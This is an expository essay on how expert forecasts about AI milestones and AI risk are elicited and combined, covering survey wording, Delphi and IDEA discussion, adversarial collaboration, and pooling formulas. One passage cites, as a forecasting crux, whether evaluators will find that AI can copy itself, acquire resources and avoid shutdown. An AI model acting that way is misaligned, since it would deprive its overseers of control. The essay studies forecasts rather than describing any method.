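An expected share of votes is not a probability. As Bouchard points out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal worked through the difference for LEAP, and a simple case with similar numbers shows how large it can be. Suppose that an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway, because the panellists disagree about what counts as rapid. The expected share is then

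0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

LEAP scored this question by squared error, so 36% is also the answer with the best expected score. The error is larger in the other direction. If an expert with the same view of the panel answers 23%, the implied chance of rapid progress is p in the equation

p × 90% + (1 − p) × 20% = 23%

which gives a p of about 4%. An analyst can recover p only by knowing what the expert expects the panel to do in each case, and LEAP did not ask. The two numbers are sure to agree only if the expert expects the whole panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens and never to see it otherwise.

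It's also unclear which question the experts thought they were answering. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the numbers should represent. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. A footnote in the report described yet another quantity, the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure how to interpret the results, even if they are labelled correctly.

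Bouchard raised the problem in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast of rapid progress impossible to score. The panel's votes can be counted, so the institute can pay for accuracy and find out who forecasts well. Ezra Karger of the institute adds that the question separates an expert's personal view from a forecast of the group, so a panellist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still predict sensibly what the others will say.

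These are good reasons to ask about votes, but the answer can't replace the expert's own probability. An expert who says 50% may be torn about the future of AI, or may expect the panel to vote at random. titotal proposes asking for the probability of each scenario directly, and then asking how the panel will vote, perhaps separately for each scenario. The first answer shows what the expert believes, and the institute can score the predictions about votes. This would make the survey longer. The dispute affects one of the 18 questions in the report, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the others.

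Bouchard also objects to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have robots that load the dishwasher. Anyone who expects less has to choose "slow" as the best match, and may take it as the minimum to expect. Murphy replies that "best matching" covers outcomes outside the range, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard, in a comment on titotal's post, put the chance of the slow scenario happening by the end of 2030 below 1 in 1,000. Part of this disagreement is about what AI could already do in 2025, so the scenario question mixes judgements of the present with forecasts. It is impossible to tell from a single version of the question whether the scenarios also anchored the panel. To find out, the institute would have to give a random part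 of the panel different scenarios and compare the answers.

### Noise, or no settled belief

One interpretation is that experts hold a distribution and wording distorts it. Suppose a group believes b, and version v of a question adds an error e(v), so that the average answer is b + e(v). A larger sample reduces the effect of differences between respondents on the average but does not change e(v). Averaging over several versions gives b plus the average error, which equals b only if the errors cancel.

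Grace defends ESPAI partly by pointing to this approach. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who explained their thinking aloud, and it knew from earlier waves that wording affects the answers. It deliberately kept the different versions to measure and reduce the effect, and it says in its reports that the answers are sensitive to wording. That is better than asking one version and never learning how much its wording mattered, but nothing shows that averaging the versions cancels their errors. The two formats for HLMI put the 50% point at 20 and 40 years, and respondents' actual beliefs could match either figure or lie outside that range. The pooled date depends on which versions the analyst happened to include and in what proportions, so adding a third format could change it.

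The other interpretation is that there is no b. Respondents may have only a loose sense that human-level AI is near or far, and work out a number when asked for one. Adamczewski raises this possibility in a footnote, saying that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. He considers the point rather philosophical and argues that useful results require some averaging. He says that anyone who refuses to combine HLMI and FAOL because the answers differ should also refuse to combine fixed years with fixed probabilities, which ESPAI has always done.

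The HLMI and FAOL dates are hard to reconcile with respondents having a settled distribution, unless they understood the two milestones very differently. Yet the answers also change when the wording stays the same, so they are not just products of the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Both changes were statistically significant among the respondents who named years, so they don't depend on how the analysts combined the formats. In 2023, even the format that gave later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

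The surveys seem to measure real changes of opinion better than they measure dates. An exception is the period from 2016 to 2022, when the HLMI date moved a year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. This record would best fit beliefs that are real but vague, which can change in response to news but aren't precise enough to determine whether the median should be 2042 or 2098.

Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent across wordings, and that experts disagree so much that they must be fairly inaccurate individually, on average. She adds that we can't tell from this whether the group's combined judgement is good. She is right about disagreement between experts, because their errors may cancel. Her point is less reassuring about wording, because a particular wording can push everyone who sees it in the same direction.

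The two interpretations would predict different results if the same person answered both versions. A researcher could show an expert that they had given HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years under one wording and 30% under the other, and ask them to resolve the conflict. If the expert settles on a figure and later repeats it under a third wording, they probably had a belief to elicit, or have at least formed one since. If each new wording produces a new figure, the average will only reflect which wordings were used. ESPAI's current design rules out this test because it keeps each respondent in one format throughout to avoid confusion. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could include the test. Murphy said in November 2025 that the panel's surveys already include experiments on framing, with results to follow.

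## Should experts confer before their answers are combined?

Two experts may give different answers because they know different things or because they understood the question differently. If they talk before the analyst pools their answers, they can share what they know and clear up misunderstandings, but they can also talk each other into the same mistake. Elicitation procedures differ in how much contact they allow between experts, and at which step.

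### From no contact to an agreed curve

The four procedures in the table all start with private answers.

| Procedure | What the experts exchange next | Who gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | Nothing | Each expert alone, at the first attempt |
| Delphi | Anonymous answers, ideally with reasons, which a facilitator passes on | Each expert alone, after one or more rounds of feedback |
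| IDEA | Answers and reasons, in direct discussion | Each expert alone and anonymously, after the discussion |
| SHELF | Fitted curves and reasons, in direct discussion | The group together |

ESPAI collects separate answers, so the pooling rule does all the combining.

Delphi adds feedback. Suppose experts A, B and C from the earlier example give medians of 4, 15 and 50 years. A facilitator sends all three numbers back to the experts without names, preferably with the reasons behind them, and asks for new answers. The experts never deal with each other directly. Delphi originally aimed for consensus after a few rounds, but modern users may instead pool the answers from the last round.

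*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which lets the experts confer. A, B and C first answer alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them in person, by email or on a website, while a facilitator encourages them to explain their differences. They may have to reveal who gave which answer. But each then gives a second answer anonymously, so C can stay at 50 years without having to defend it in front of the others. The experts don't have to agree, and the analyst pools their second answers with whichever rule suits the study.

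In SHELF, the group has to settle on one curve. The facilitator shows everyone's private curves and leads a discussion of them. A and C are unlikely to hold the same beliefs afterward, so the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the private curves and hearing the discussion. C may still expect a 50-year wait but accept that such an observer would take A's reasons seriously. The specialists in O'Hagan's workshop on long-term illness produced their forecast this way. The experts do the weighting themselves, so the analyst needs no formula. But outsiders can't check how much weight each view received, and another group might weigh the same evidence differently.

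### What experts gain and lose by talking

If A has been forecasting a laboratory demonstration and C a product on sale, pooling their answers mixes forecasts of two different events. A short conversation would reveal this, but Delphi makes it harder to discover because the experts can't question each other. Hanea and colleagues cite a Delphi exercise on probability distributions that had long delays, possibly because the participants had too little contact with each other and with the facilitator to clear up what the questions meant. Discussion also lets experts share evidence. If only B knows that a promising result failed to replicate, A and C can't allow for it until B tells them.

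The main danger of conferring is conformity. In an ordinary meeting, people may defer to a confident or eminent colleague, or give up an unusual view because they don't want to argue for it. Groups can also become more extreme or more confident than their evidence justifies. Delphi guards against conformity by hiding names throughout, and IDEA by making the second answer anonymous. SHELF relies more on the facilitator to prevent it, since the experts agree on the final curve in front of one another.

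Even polite, well-informed discussion may cost some independence, and a simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that n experts make unbiased errors with the same variance σ², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If ten experts' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the error of their average has variance 0.28σ². If discussion raises the correlation to 0.5, that variance rises to 0.55σ². Discussion would then have to cut each expert's error variance by about half to keep the average as accurate as before.

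Discussion can cause this loss but doesn't always. Hanea and colleagues report that in their data the correlation between participants' answers, given the actual outcomes, was effectively the same before and after discussion. Participants apparently learned from each other without their errors becoming more alike.

### Does discussion make forecasts more accurate?

The data came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people used IDEA to give probabilities for political, economic and military events, most of which would be resolved within 12 months. They worked online in groups of about ten and answered 155 questions in total. Most participants' average Brier scores improved after discussion. Those who wrote more comments and shared or read more material also tended to score better, but this could be because diligent people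 both participate more and forecast better.

As Hanea and colleagues acknowledge, the study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so a second look at the question may have been enough to improve the scores. There is another reason for caution, because individual scores can improve even when the pooled forecast does not. A, B and C gave the milestone a 90%, 30% and 3% chance of arriving within 10 years, an average of 41%. Suppose that each of them sees the others' numbers and moves halfway to the average, without learning anything about AI:

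| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from A, B and C | 90%, 30%, 3% | 65.5%, 35.5%, 22% |
| Average individual Brier score if the milestone arrives | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average individual Brier score if it does not | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pooled probability | 41% | 41% |

The individual scores improve by about 0.10 whatever happens, but the pooled forecast and its score do not change. For an analyst who will pool the answers anyway, the relevant comparison is between the pooled forecasts before and after discussion.

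Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion, but in the same data more confident people were not reliably more accurate. Confidence was also unrelated to how active people were in the discussion. Hanea and colleagues speculate that merely seeing other people's ranges made participants more confident.

Research on Delphi is similarly mixed. Accuracy often improves over the rounds, but answers can converge without getting closer to the truth. Gains in accuracy seem to depend on feedback that includes the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament, also found that structured discussion improved performance. Its forecasters exchanged arguments and predictions under online names, without IDEA's formal feedback on first answers.

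Overall, the evidence favours letting experts exchange arguments and then answer again in private. But it comes mostly from short-term questions about world events, and from people with little motive to protect their status or withhold information. AI researchers may want to protect their status if they have taken public positions on timelines, and may withhold information if they know of unpublished results that their employer wants to keep secret. LEAP could run a better test by randomly assigning AI experts to answer twice alone, to see only each other's numbers before answering again, or to discuss their reasons as well. It could then compare the groups' pooled forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or two.

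### Delphi studies on AI

Researchers have used Delphi fairly often to study AI, though mostly for purposes other than predicting when milestones will be reached. In 2025, Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies on AI futures. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) cites that review to show how little of this work deals with governance, and examines the tensions that experts see in the development of European AI governance. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025.

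Such studies can show where opinions converge. They are much less able to show whether the feedback made anyone more accurate, because researchers have no known outcome against which to score a view on governance or a rating of a catastrophe that has not occurred.

### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get experts and superforecasters to persuade each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. AI experts continued to think extinction due to AI this century was far more likely than superforecasters did, even though the two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments. The tournament's experts also gave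 a higher chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, at 6% compared with the superforecasters' 1%, according to Karger in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants may have been new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The Forecasting Research Institute's next project, summarised in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, addressed this objection. In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing together, online and in video calls, to find out why they disagreed.

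| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
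| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The forecasts are group medians. "Existential catastrophe" means extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. "Severe harm" is broader and includes half the population dying or average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

The gap between the two groups' medians for existential catastrophe shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its median. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were about 333 times those implied by the sceptics' at the start, and still about 208 times at the end.

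Even this modest convergence may have had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to public and policymaker attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In addition, the institute had picked people with strongly opposed views, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give somewhat less extreme ones when asked again.

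### Why the disagreement lasted

Lack of effort does not explain the two groups' disagreement well. Each could summarise the other's arguments accurately, both during the project and in later surveys. They still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours of work, and Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement, though nobody has tried it.

Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of the disagreement. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between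 a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. It would raise their forecast of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%, still far below the other group's.

The disagreement was largely about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, and their forecasts of severe harm over 1,000 years differed by only ten points. The concerned group placed most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. (Karger warns that the agreement on very capable AI may be partly verbal, because the two groups may have imagined different systems when they read the same definition.)

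The disagreement about timing reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future and wanted to see AI systems display dangerous abilities. A longer version of a theoretical argument is unlikely to persuade someone who distrusts such arguments.

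*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents must reach the same probability if they have identical priors (the probabilities they hold before seeing the evidence) and common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Because the two groups continued to disagree, they must have failed to meet at least one of these conditions. The condition most obviously in doubt is identical priors, and people with different priors can understand every argument and still come to different conclusions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to conclude that either group was being unreasonable.

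The disagreement also doesn't show which group is right. Sarma and colleagues suggest, based on the tournament's result, that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to transformative events far in the future. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the disagreement, since the superforecasters could be right and the experts wrong. The disagreement implies only that at least one group's forecast is a poor estimate of the risk, and months of discussion did not reveal which.

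The study also doesn't show that AI experts in general can't be persuaded. It had only 22 participants, and its concerned members came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the effective altruism community. A panel with more moderate views might have converged more. But limited persuasion seems to be normal when committed opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses from scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

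### Pooling a divided panel

When a panel stays split, the pooled forecast depends heavily on who is on it. If every participant had given their group's final median, the average over all 22 would be about 10%. With 20 sceptics and two concerned members, it would be about 2%. Forecasts within a group may also not be independent. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information. Still, eleven people who look to one another in this way provide less evidence than eleven who reached the same view separately.

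An analyst with a panel like this should publish each camp's distribution and reasons next to the pooled result, along with the answers from before the discussion. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need a consensus less than they need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values. For some decisions, the gap between the camps may matter less than one would expect from its size. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one of them argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warrants the same policy response as a 25% chance.

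## Which formula should combine the distributions?

An ordinary average of the divided panel's forecasts put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 10%, but another formula can give a very different result. Suppose again that 11 participants say 0.12% and 11 say 20%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds and converting it back to a probability gives 1.7%. The median is about 10%, halfway between the two groups, but one more participant saying 0.12% would lower it to 0.12%. Since the choice of formula can change the result even when the forecasts stay the same, an analyst needs a reason for preferring one formula to another.

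### The standard rules

Experts A, B and C gave an AI milestone a 90%, 30% and 3% chance of arriving within 10 years. The linear pool is the weighted average of these probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. An analyst who has tested the experts may give them different weights, but without such tests the usual choice is 1/n for each of the n experts. To pool whole distributions, the analyst takes the same weighted average of the heights of the experts' CDFs at every year.

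The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. For each possible outcome x, the analyst raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results. A constant c then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

P(x) = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ

With only two outcomes, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds, p/(1 − p). A's odds are 9, B's are 0.43 and C's are 0.031. The cube root of their product is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 33%. Extremising then raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%.

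Quantile averaging works on years instead of probabilities. If Qᵢ(θ) is the year by which expert i's curve reaches the probability θ, the pooled curve reaches θ in the year

Q(θ) = w₁Q₁(θ) + w₂Q₂(θ) + … + wₙQₙ(θ)

The experts' 10% quantiles are 2, 5 and 20 years, which average to a pooled 10% quantile of 9 years. The pooled median is 23 years and the pooled 90% quantile is 67 years.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance within 10 years |
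|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (90% + 30% + 3%)/3 | 41% |
| Median | Middle of the three probabilities | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | (9 × 0.43 × 0.031)^(1/3) = 0.49, converted to a probability | 33% |
| Extremised with a = 1.5 | 0.49^1.5 = 0.35, converted to a probability | 26% |
| Quantile averaging | Read from the curve through 9, 23 and 67 years | A little over 10% |

Quantile averaging gives such a low figure because years have no upper limit. A's early dates can bring the average down by only a few years, while C's late dates can raise it by decades. In the linear pool, A's near-certainty contributes 30 of the 41 percentage points.

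An analyst who has only the experts' medians (4, 15 and 50 years) faces the same choice. The mean of these medians is 23 years, their median is 15 and their geometric mean is 14.4. If C had said 500 years instead of 50, the mean would rise to 173 and the geometric mean to 31, but the median would not change.

### Should disagreement widen the pooled curve?

The linear pool and quantile averaging always have the same mean, as Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) explain in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a study of pooled forecasts of infectious disease. They differ in how disagreement between forecasts affects the spread. In an example from that study, one model forecasts 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10 and another forecasts 120 with a standard deviation of 5, both normally distributed. Their linear pool has two peaks, one near each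 forecast, and a standard deviation of 12.7. Quantile averaging gives a single peak at 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. It is narrower because the high and low forecasts average out, whereas in the linear pool the distance between them adds to the variance.

The logarithmic pool of the same two forecasts would be narrower still, with a single hump at 116 and a standard deviation of 6.3. The hump is closer to 120 because multiplying the curves gives more weight to the more concentrated forecast. This helps if confident experts know more, but in the forecasting tournament that tested the IDEA protocol, the more confident experts were not reliably more accurate.

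Howerton and colleagues argue that when no outcomes are available for testing the rules, the analyst should choose according to why the forecasts differ. The linear pool treats each forecast as a possible future. Quantile averaging treats them all as imperfect readings of one underlying distribution, which differ through a kind of sampling error. If A thinks that existing methods will reach the milestone and C thinks it requires a breakthrough, averaging their years gives a date in between that neither view supports, so the linear pool makes more sense. If A and C instead extrapolated the same trend with small random errors, averaging their years would help to cancel those errors. Surveys of AI experts probably contain both kinds of difference. The persuasion study found that opposed camps started from different pictures of how the world changes, which favours the linear pool, but some of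 the spread in ESPAI comes from wording.

Because the linear pool preserves disagreement, it is underconfident when the experts are already well calibrated. Suppose one forecaster has seen how a coin landed and says 100% or 0% for heads, while another has seen nothing and says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their linear pool is always 75% or 25%, even though heads comes up every time the pool is 75% and never when it is 25%. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves more generally that the underconfidence grows in proportion to the average disagreement between the forecasts. It also shows that quantile averaging is better calibrated than the linear pool under certain conditions, but still not fully calibrated. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* adopts quantile averaging partly because the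 linear pool of already calibrated forecasts was too wide.

Human experts' own ranges, by contrast, are usually too narrow, so the extra width of a linear pool can bring the group closer to calibration. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports theory and data that support this, except when the experts are overconfident and also think alike. Their forecasts then differ too little to widen the pool much, and it may remain overconfident. This could happen with AI researchers who share an error.

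Several rules let the analyst adjust the width of the pooled distribution. Exterior trimming drops the highest and lowest probabilities for each year and averages the rest, which narrows the distribution. Trimming as much as possible leaves only the median. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Interior trimming drops the middle values instead, which widens the distribution and suits experts whose forecasts are overconfident and close together.

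There is also a formula that can make the linear pool either narrower or wider. Gneiting and Ranjan's beta-transformed linear pool, set out in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), passes the average CDF through a second curve:

G(y) = B[w₁F₁(y) + … + wₙFₙ(y)]

Here Fᵢ is expert i's CDF and B is the CDF of a beta distribution with two shape parameters. If both parameters equal 1, B leaves probabilities unchanged. If both equal 2, the 41% in the running example becomes 37%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) estimates the parameters from past forecasts and their outcomes. No such data exist for a milestone that happens only once, so an analyst would have to guess the parameters or borrow them from other questions.

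### What each rule preserves

Theorists have also listed properties that a sensible pool might have and proved which rules have them. Elkin and Pettigrew survey this work in *Opinion Pooling* (2024) and find that every rule that produces a single pooled distribution lacks some attractive property.

The linear pool gives the same result whether an analyst merges categories before or after pooling. For example, they can pool the chance of arrival in the 2030s and the chance of arrival in the 2040s, then add the two. The total equals the pooled chance of arrival between 2030 and 2049.

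With a logarithmic pool, the probability of an event can depend on how the analyst divides the other outcomes. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan agrees about no rain but swaps the other two figures. If the analyst uses only two categories, rain and no rain, the pooled chance of no rain is 50%. With all three categories it is 51% (Elkin and Pettigrew print 52%), although both men said 50%. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is lower than their average, so the categories on which the experts disagree lose probability when the analyst rescales the results to sum to 100%. For an AI milestone, a logarithmic pool over decades can therefore differ from one over single years. Taking the geometric mean of odds separately for each year's CDF value gives another curve.

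Consistency under merging can be a drawback. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a Mr. X who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He also asks them, for each state, how likely it is that Nixon lives there and is an extraterrestrial. The detailed answers may show that one professor deserves no weight. If Mr. X merges the categories and looks only at the probabilities for the two states, he loses that evidence. A rule that must give the same result before and after merging, with the same weights, can't use it. Similarly, an expert's forecast for one decade may look sensible until the analyst sees the rest of the curve.

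The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. New evidence has the same effect whether it arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a new result appears, and A, B and C agree that it is twice as likely if the milestone will arrive within 10 years as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each of them should double their odds:

| | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
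| Before the new result | 41% | 33% |
| Experts update, then the analyst pools | 49% | 50% |
| Analyst pools, then updates the pool | 58% | 50% |

With the linear pool, the answer depends on whether the analyst surveys the experts before or after the evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew are not much troubled by this. In another of their examples, Daniel thinks that a horse probably won yesterday's race and Fang thinks it probably lost. When they learn that it won, Daniel has shown better judgement, so he should have more weight from then on. By a theorem of Raiffa's, each expert's new weight should be proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that the expert gave to the evidence. In the running example, this raises A's weight from 33% to 45%, and the pooled answer is then 58% whether the survey comes before or after the evidence.

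This defence works in principle, but to adjust the weights, the analyst must know how probable each expert thought the new evidence was, and surveys such as ESPAI don't collect those probabilities for every result that might appear. An analyst who keeps equal weights from one survey to the next will get the inconsistency in the table.

No rule can be consistent in all these ways unless it simply copies one expert, and the proof takes two steps:

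- Suppose that when all the experts give an event the same probability, the pool must give it too, and that the pooled probability of any event may depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. With three or more outcomes, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes, only the linear pool meets both conditions.
- Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool can be externally Bayesian for every set of opinions only if one expert has all the weight.

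This conclusion doesn't apply to the logarithmic pool, because the first step only partly holds for it. The pool preserves a distribution that all the experts share, but it can change the probability of a single event even when they all agree on that probability, as the rain example shows.

The linear pool can also fail to preserve independence that every expert accepts. Suppose one expert gives each of two milestones a 90% chance, another gives each a 10% chance, and both regard the milestones as independent. The linear pool gives each milestone 50%, but it gives 41% to both happening, instead of 25%. Under the pooled distribution, the arrival of one milestone would raise the probability of the other to 82%. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a serious fault, because a group that bets on such probabilities can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Yet the link makes some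 sense to an outsider, since the arrival of one milestone suggests that the optimistic expert was right. Applying the logarithmic pool to the four possible combinations of outcomes gives 25% for both happening. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves that this rule keeps separate variables independent, though Elkin and Pettigrew point out that it does not preserve every judgement of independence between events.

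In response to these failures, several statisticians, including Lindley, have argued that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so doesn't have to behave like one (cited in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, 2022). This is a fair answer if the pool only summarises what a panel thinks. It is less convincing if an agency will keep updating the pooled forecast and acting on it, because the agency is then using the pool as a belief.

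The choice of formula can also depend on how the forecast will be scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* matches each proper scoring rule with a pooling method, and the Brier score's match is the linear pool. If the milestone arrives within 10 years, the pooled 41% scores 0.35, while the three experts average 0.48. If it doesn't, the pool scores 0.17 and the experts average 0.30. The pool improves on the average expert by 0.13 in both cases, and no other pooled probability guarantees as much. The geometric mean of odds offers the same kind of guarantee under the logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability given to what actually happened. The logarithmic score penalises an expert far more heavily than the Brier score does for calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens, so an analyst who considers the difference between 1% and 0.1% important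 has a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds.

That reason has limits. Adamczewski compares a pair of experts who say 1% and 10% with a pair who say 0.1% and 10%. The linear pool is about 5% for both pairs, whereas the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean uses the information in the extreme answer, but Adamczewski says this is wise only if such answers deserve to be taken at face value. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool, also using experts who say 1% and 10%. If exactly one of them is right and the analyst has no idea which, the laws of probability give the average, 5.5%. The two rules differ much more when one expert's probability is far higher than the other's. If one engineer says that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a million, a cautious driver would stay off the bridge. The average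 is about 25%, but the geometric mean of odds is only about 0.1%.

### When to extremise

A group of experts may have grounds for more confidence than any one of its members. Elkin and Pettigrew retell a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident that a drug dose is right and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging the two would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%. Intuitively, though, the colleague's agreement is further evidence that the dose is right, so the doctor should become more confident.

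A simple model shows when this intuition holds. Suppose that all the experts start from the same odds b and then each sees a separate piece of evidence, independent of the others' evidence given the outcome. Dividing expert i's final odds by b isolates the strength of that expert's evidence. Someone who had seen everything would multiply the pieces together:

odds = b × (o₁/b) × (o₂/b) × … × (oₙ/b)

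If the doctors started from even odds (b = 1), this gives 99.9%. The formula is then the geometric mean of odds raised to the power n, which is a form of extremising. If the experts have all seen the same evidence, each has already counted it, and the right power is 1. If their evidence partly overlaps, a power between 1 and n is a reasonable compromise.

*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) describes an axiom from which Dietrich and List reach a similar result. They require that when one expert updates on private evidence, the pool should change as if the analyst had applied that evidence to it directly. If B learns something that doubles B's odds, the geometric mean of the three experts' odds rises by a factor of only 1.26, while the product of their odds doubles, as the axiom requires.

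The same multiplication goes badly wrong with public evidence. If all three experts read the same paper and double their odds, the product rises eightfold, because the rule counts the paper three times. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) states the general result that a logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian if its weights add up to 1, and extremising makes them add up to more. (Elkin and Pettigrew credit rules with any weights with this property, but they consider only evidence that rules some possibilities out entirely.)

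The starting point matters as much as the overlap. If A, B and C all started from a 50% chance of arrival within 10 years (b = 1), the formula gives a probability of 11%. If they all started from 20% (b = 0.25), the same answers give 66%. Under the model, extremising should push a probability away from the experts' starting point, rather than away from 50% as is usually described. With the milder power of 1.5, a starting point of 50% gives 26% and one of 20% gives 41%, so b even determines whether the correction raises or lowers the probability.

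For AI milestones, neither quantity is known. Much of the evidence is public, which supports a power close to 1, although employees of AI companies may know about unpublished results. There is no agreed base rate to use for b. Extremising around 50% at every year would also leave the median date unchanged and narrow the distribution around it, which is hard to justify when individual experts already tend to be overconfident.

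### Tests on questions with known answers

Theory narrows the choice, but researchers can also test the rules on questions whose answers are known. For continuous quantities, the evidence conflicts. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the rules on 49 expert studies and tested each pool's statistical accuracy, meaning whether the true values fell between its quantiles about as often as they should. At the 5% significance level, the test rejected quantile averaging in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only two. Quantile averaging gave the most informative distributions on average, but they were often too narrow.

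*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) found the opposite with economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. Quantile averaging performed better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. The two studies used different experts and different standards, and a narrow distribution can score well but fail a strict calibration test. Cooke's studies are probably closer to the AI case, since their specialists judged uncertain quantities in structured elicitations instead of regularly forecasting the same economic variables. Those studies support the linear pool when experts' own ranges are too narrow.

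For yes-or-no events, odds have done better. Satopää and colleagues pooled answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions in 2014. The geometric mean of odds beat both the linear pool and the median, and extremising improved it further. But the best power could lie anywhere between 1.2 and 3.9, so even this large dataset could not determine it precisely. An informal analysis of 899 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found the same order (lower scores are better):

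| Rule | Brier score, all forecasts equal | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
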